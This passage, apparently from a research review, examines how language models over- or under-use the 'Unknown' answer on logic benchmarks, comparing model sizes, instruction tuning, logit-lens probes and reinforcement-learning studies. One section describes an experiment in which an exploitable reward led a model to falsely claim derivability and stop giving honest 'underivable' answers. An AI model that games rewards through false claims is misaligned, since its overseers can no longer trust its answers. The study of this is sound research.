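The last column, calculated from unrounded figures, shows how well a model separates Unknown items from the rest.

In each pair, the larger model had higher recall on all three labels. The larger Qwen and Llama models are both about nine times the size of the smaller ones, but recall on Unknown rose by 47 points for Qwen and only 10 for Llama. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come at the small end of the size range.

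Other Llama releases fit this pattern. Recall on Unknown was 8% for Llama-3.2-1B and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. These models also come from different releases, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap, because the 8B models from releases 3 and 3.1 were only 5 points apart.

The smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, did badly on Unknown because they answered True to most items. Qwen-2.5-1.5B answered True 58% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B answered Unknown to 7.6% of the Unknown items and 6.5% of the others, so there is no clear evidence that it could tell them apart.

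As this tendency weakens, models answer False instead of True on a larger share of the Unknown questions they get wrong. That share was 17% for Llama-3.2-1B, 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Llama-3-70B. It rose from 37% to 51% between the two Qwen models and hardly changed between GPT-4o-mini (66%) and GPT-4o (63%). Above about 8 billion parameters, size seems to affect how many Unknown questions a model gets wrong more than which wrong answer it gives.

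When problems were written as formulas instead of sentences, the larger model in each pair was again better at telling Unknown items from the others, although the difference between the two GPT models could be due to chance. GPT-4o recognized slightly fewer of the Unknown items than GPT-4o-mini (58% against 60%), but it also wrongly answered Unknown on fewer of the True and False items (13% against 21%).

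### The same families on JustLogic

JustLogic gives a different picture of the Llama and GPT pairs. The last column below shows how many of a model's True and False answers were right, calculated from the published results of Chen and colleagues:

| Model | Recall: True | Recall: False | Recall: Unknown | False Unknowns, as a share of determinate items | Precision on True and False combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
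| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 47% | 68% | 17% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55% | 40% | 96% | 35% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 33% | 94% | 53% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 45% | 93% | 35% | 74% |

Llama-3-70B scored 28 points higher than Llama-3-8B on Unknown but 3 and 7 points lower on True and False, drops small enough to be due to chance. The kinds of mistakes changed more clearly, because on items whose correct answer was True or False, the larger model confused the two about 18% of the time, compared with about 30% for the smaller model, but wrongly answered Unknown twice as often. The larger model gave fewer True and False answers, but a larger share of them were correct.

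The two GPT models were almost equal on Unknown. GPT-4o did better only on the other labels, especially True, where its recall was more than twice as high. GPT-4o, the larger model, gave fewer false Unknowns, whereas the larger Llama gave more than the smaller one.

In JustLogic, most Unknown statements do not appear in the premises. This surface cue may explain why three of these four models have such similar recall on Unknown, since a model that can use it has little room left to improve on that label. Llama-3-8B may be too weak to use the cue reliably.

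The errors also depend a lot on the items and prompts. The same July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered Unknown about four times as often on JustLogic as on FOLIO's English problems.

False Unknowns also fell with size among the reasoning models on JustLogic. The rate was about 43% for o1-mini and 31% for o1, though o1 answered only 49 determinate items, so the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek's R1 had a rate of 20%, while a much smaller 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output had a rate of 38%. Learning from R1's written reasoning evidently did not give the smaller model R1's ability to find proofs.

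Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker a model is, the more its recall on Unknown exceeds its average recall on True and False. This gap was smallest for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models, at 10.6 points, and largest for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, at 65.3. Llama-3-8B is an exception. It had the second-lowest accuracy but also the second-smallest gap, about 15 points, because it mostly confused True with False instead of overusing Unknown.

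### Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning

All the models so far had been trained to follow instructions. Ling and colleagues examined the effect of that training by testing Google's Gemma 4 models in four sizes (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B), which range from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. At each size they tested a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which Google trained further to answer requests.

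The items again came from FLD and FOLIO, and the correct answer was always True or False, so every Unknown answer was wrong. Larger instruction-tuned models answered Unknown less often than smaller ones, while larger base models did so more often. At the two largest sizes, base and instruction-tuned models gave these wrong answers at almost the same rate.

At the two smallest sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of false Unknowns. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 more points of false Unknowns. At the two largest sizes, instruction tuning raised accuracy but added almost no false Unknowns.

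Ling and colleagues call this ratio a "tax" and suggest that, at a ratio of about 1, the extra false Unknowns roughly cancel the gain in accuracy. But in their own results for three commercial models, accuracy was only 5.6 points lower for every 10 additional points of false Unknowns, since a model would have got many of these items wrong anyway. At that rate, a little under half the gain would remain.

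Small base models may give few false Unknowns only because they rarely use the label. That was true of Llama-3.2-1B on FOLIO. It may also be true of the small Gemma base models, since nobody had trained them to choose from a list of options. The Gemma comparison had no items whose correct answer was Unknown, so it can't show whether instruction tuning made the models better at recognizing such items or just more likely to answer Unknown.

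The two versions also received the problems in different formats, which may explain some of the difference in their results. The base models continued a plain text that ended with the word "Reasoning", while the instruction-tuned models received the same text as a chat message.

### What a look inside Olmo 3 can show

Instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or person scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two methods by comparing three versions of Olmo-3-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

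The researchers used the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a word. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to earlier layers too, which shows which word would be most likely if the model stopped there. They compared the odds of "UNKNOWN" against "PROVED" and "DISPROVED" combined, with and without Unknown as an option.

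At the last layer, adding the option raised the logarithm of these odds by 5.4 in the base model, 11.7 in the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and 0.6 in the model trained with reinforcement learning. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds rose about 220-fold, 120,000-fold and 1.8-fold, respectively. Ling and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the models' bias towards Unknown.

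The measurements do not establish a bias toward UNKNOWN. The prompt without the UNKNOWN option tells the model to answer with exactly one word, PROVED or DISPROVED. A model that follows instructions well should give UNKNOWN almost no probability under that prompt and a reasonable probability once the option is listed. Supervised fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, so even an unbiased model should show a large rise.

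A rise in Unknown answers also doesn't show how common they ended up being. The version trained with reinforcement learning could have answered Unknown very often under both prompts, or hardly ever, and still shown only a small rise. It would be more useful to know how often each version answers Unknown when it shouldn't, and how often it fails to when it should.

The probe was also poor at distinguishing false Unknowns from other failures. Ling and colleagues compared items the model wrongly answered Unknown with items it got wrong even when Unknown was not an option. After supervised fine-tuning, the two groups differed by only 1.0 on the same logarithmic scale, which they accept is too little for diagnosis.

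A plausible cause of false Unknowns is that training examples can approve the response "there isn't enough information" both when a question has no answer and when it was merely too hard. A model would then learn to respond that way in both cases. One could test this by training two copies of a base model on the same examples, except that one copy's data leaves out the questions that were merely too hard. If the explanation is right, that copy should answer Unknown less often when the correct answer is True or False, without missing more of the real Unknowns.

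### Training on three-label logic problems

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained a model on a three-label logic task and reported recall on each label before and after training. The closest is *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that include FOLIO and ProofWriter.

For each problem, the model writes a case for True, a case for False and a case for Unknown, then chooses between them. The proof checker Lean tests the proofs in the True and False cases, and the model gets extra reward for valid ones. The case for Unknown contains no proof, so the model can't get this extra reward for it.

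With the full system, which can also repair a failed proof up to three times when it answers a problem, Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 88.0% on FOLIO and from 69.7% to 94.0% on ProofWriter. Accuracy could have changed quite differently for each label. Rewarding proofs might reduce false Unknowns by helping the model find more proofs, or it might lead the model to give proofs where no valid ones exist.

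The test items may also favor True and False, because the team kept items with those labels only if Lean accepted a proof. This removed some of the hardest ones, and no similar check was possible for Unknown.

Reinforcement learning may have taught the models less than their gains in accuracy suggest. A simpler method that rewarded mainly the right label raised Qwen3-8B's average over six benchmarks from 90.0% to 92.7%. In a control experiment with random rewards, the average still reached 91.9%. The 0.8-point difference could be due to chance on 1,700 items.

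### How rewards can erase a label

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model sets of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a goal was derivable or underivable. There is no separate False label because the rules contain no negation, so nothing can be refuted. To answer "underivable" correctly, the model must rule out a proof of the goal. A justified Unknown also requires ruling out a disproof.

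The researchers deliberately set a reward that a model could exploit. Claiming that the goal was derivable earned a reward of *b*, even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earned *r*, but only with a correct list of everything that follows from the facts. If the model writes a correct list with probability *p*, then on an underivable problem it earns *b* every time by falsely claiming the goal is derivable, and *pr* on average by answering "underivable".

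The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *k* of *n* answers make the false claim, the expected advantage of that claim is

((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*).

The sign depends only on whether *b* is greater than *pr*, whatever the mix. The model should therefore keep answering "underivable" if *pr*/*b* is above 1. At the start *p* was 0.77, so the reward for the honest answer had to be at least 1.3 times the reward for the false claim.

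The results mostly followed this rule. The model began with about 99% recall on underivable problems. When the ratio was 0.80, recall fell to 3% or less, although the model still answered at least 97.5% of derivable problems correctly. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with such a large drop in recall.

The model could recover when the ratio *pr*/*b* started just below 1. In four runs with a ratio of 0.95, recall fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85%. Training had improved the model's lists, raising *p* to about 0.87 and *pr*/*b* above 1. A control experiment rewarded the honest answer at random, with the same average reward, so better lists did not increase the reward. All nine control runs with a ratio below 1 collapsed.

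Training on one label also affected the other. At ratios slightly above 1, recall on underivable problems first dipped to between 84% and 94%, because learning to answer "derivable" on derivable problems made that answer more likely on all problems. The reverse happened in a related task, where two models judged whether programs were correct or buggy. When the reward for finding a bug was too high, the models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy, up from 20% and 26% before training.

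The models that had collapsed no longer answered "underivable", but they still contained the information needed to do so. Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity to separate derivable from underivable problems. Afterwards, the classifier still scored a randomly chosen derivable problem higher than a randomly chosen underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

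This is stronger evidence than the Olmo probe, because the classifier directly detects the difference between the two kinds of problem. But it comes from a small model with an artificial reward. Missed or false Unknowns in commercial models may have a different cause, and the companies don't publish their rewards in enough detail to check.

The researchers also tried a reward that could make a model overuse "I don't know". On school mathematics problems, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. If the model is right with probability *p* when it answers, "I don't know" scores higher on average whenever λ is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The model was right 70% of the time, so the threshold was about 2.3. It kept answering with a penalty of about 2.9 but almost always said "I don't know" with a penalty of about 9. Training with a large enough penalty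 for wrong answers could make a model overuse Unknown in the same way.

### Does one account fit?

One tempting account is that very small models rarely answer Unknown, middling ones answer it too often, and the strongest use it about as often as they should. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a test has equal numbers of the three labels, and a model finds the proof for a share *s* of the determinate items and never invents one. When it finds no proof, the chance that Unknown is correct is

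1 / (3 − 2*s*).

If *s* is 0, all three labels are equally good guesses, and the model may as well answer True every time. If *s* is 50%, Unknown is correct half the time, and True and False are each correct a quarter of the time. Unknown is then the best guess, even though it mislabels half the determinate items as Unknown. These errors disappear as *s* approaches 100%.

The smallest models on FOLIO answered Unknown too rarely. It was correct for 32% of items, but Llama-3.2-1B chose it 7% of the time and Qwen-2.5-1.5B 11%. On JustLogic, Unknown was correct for 35% of items, and Llama-3-8B chose it 35% of the time. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o chose it too often, at 56% and 55%, while GPT-5.5 was closer to the correct share at 43%.

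But the account does not hold for model size in general. On FOLIO's English problems, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o still answered Unknown too rarely, about 25% of the time, so they did not go through a stage of overusing it on that test. The small instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models gave more false Unknowns than their larger versions, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B gave fewer than Qwen-2.5-14B. Strong models can also overuse Unknown when they cannot reason before answering, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Huang and colleagues asked it for only a label.

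The results make more sense if we separate a model's ability to tell when the answer is Unknown from its readiness to answer Unknown. Ability rose with size in all eight comparisons between models from the same release, three on FOLIO's sentences, three on its formulas and two on JustLogic. On JustLogic, for example, the difference between recall on Unknown and the rate of false Unknowns rose from 50 to 61 points for the Llama models and from 41 to 58 for the GPT models. Readiness rose with size in some of the eight comparisons and fell in others.
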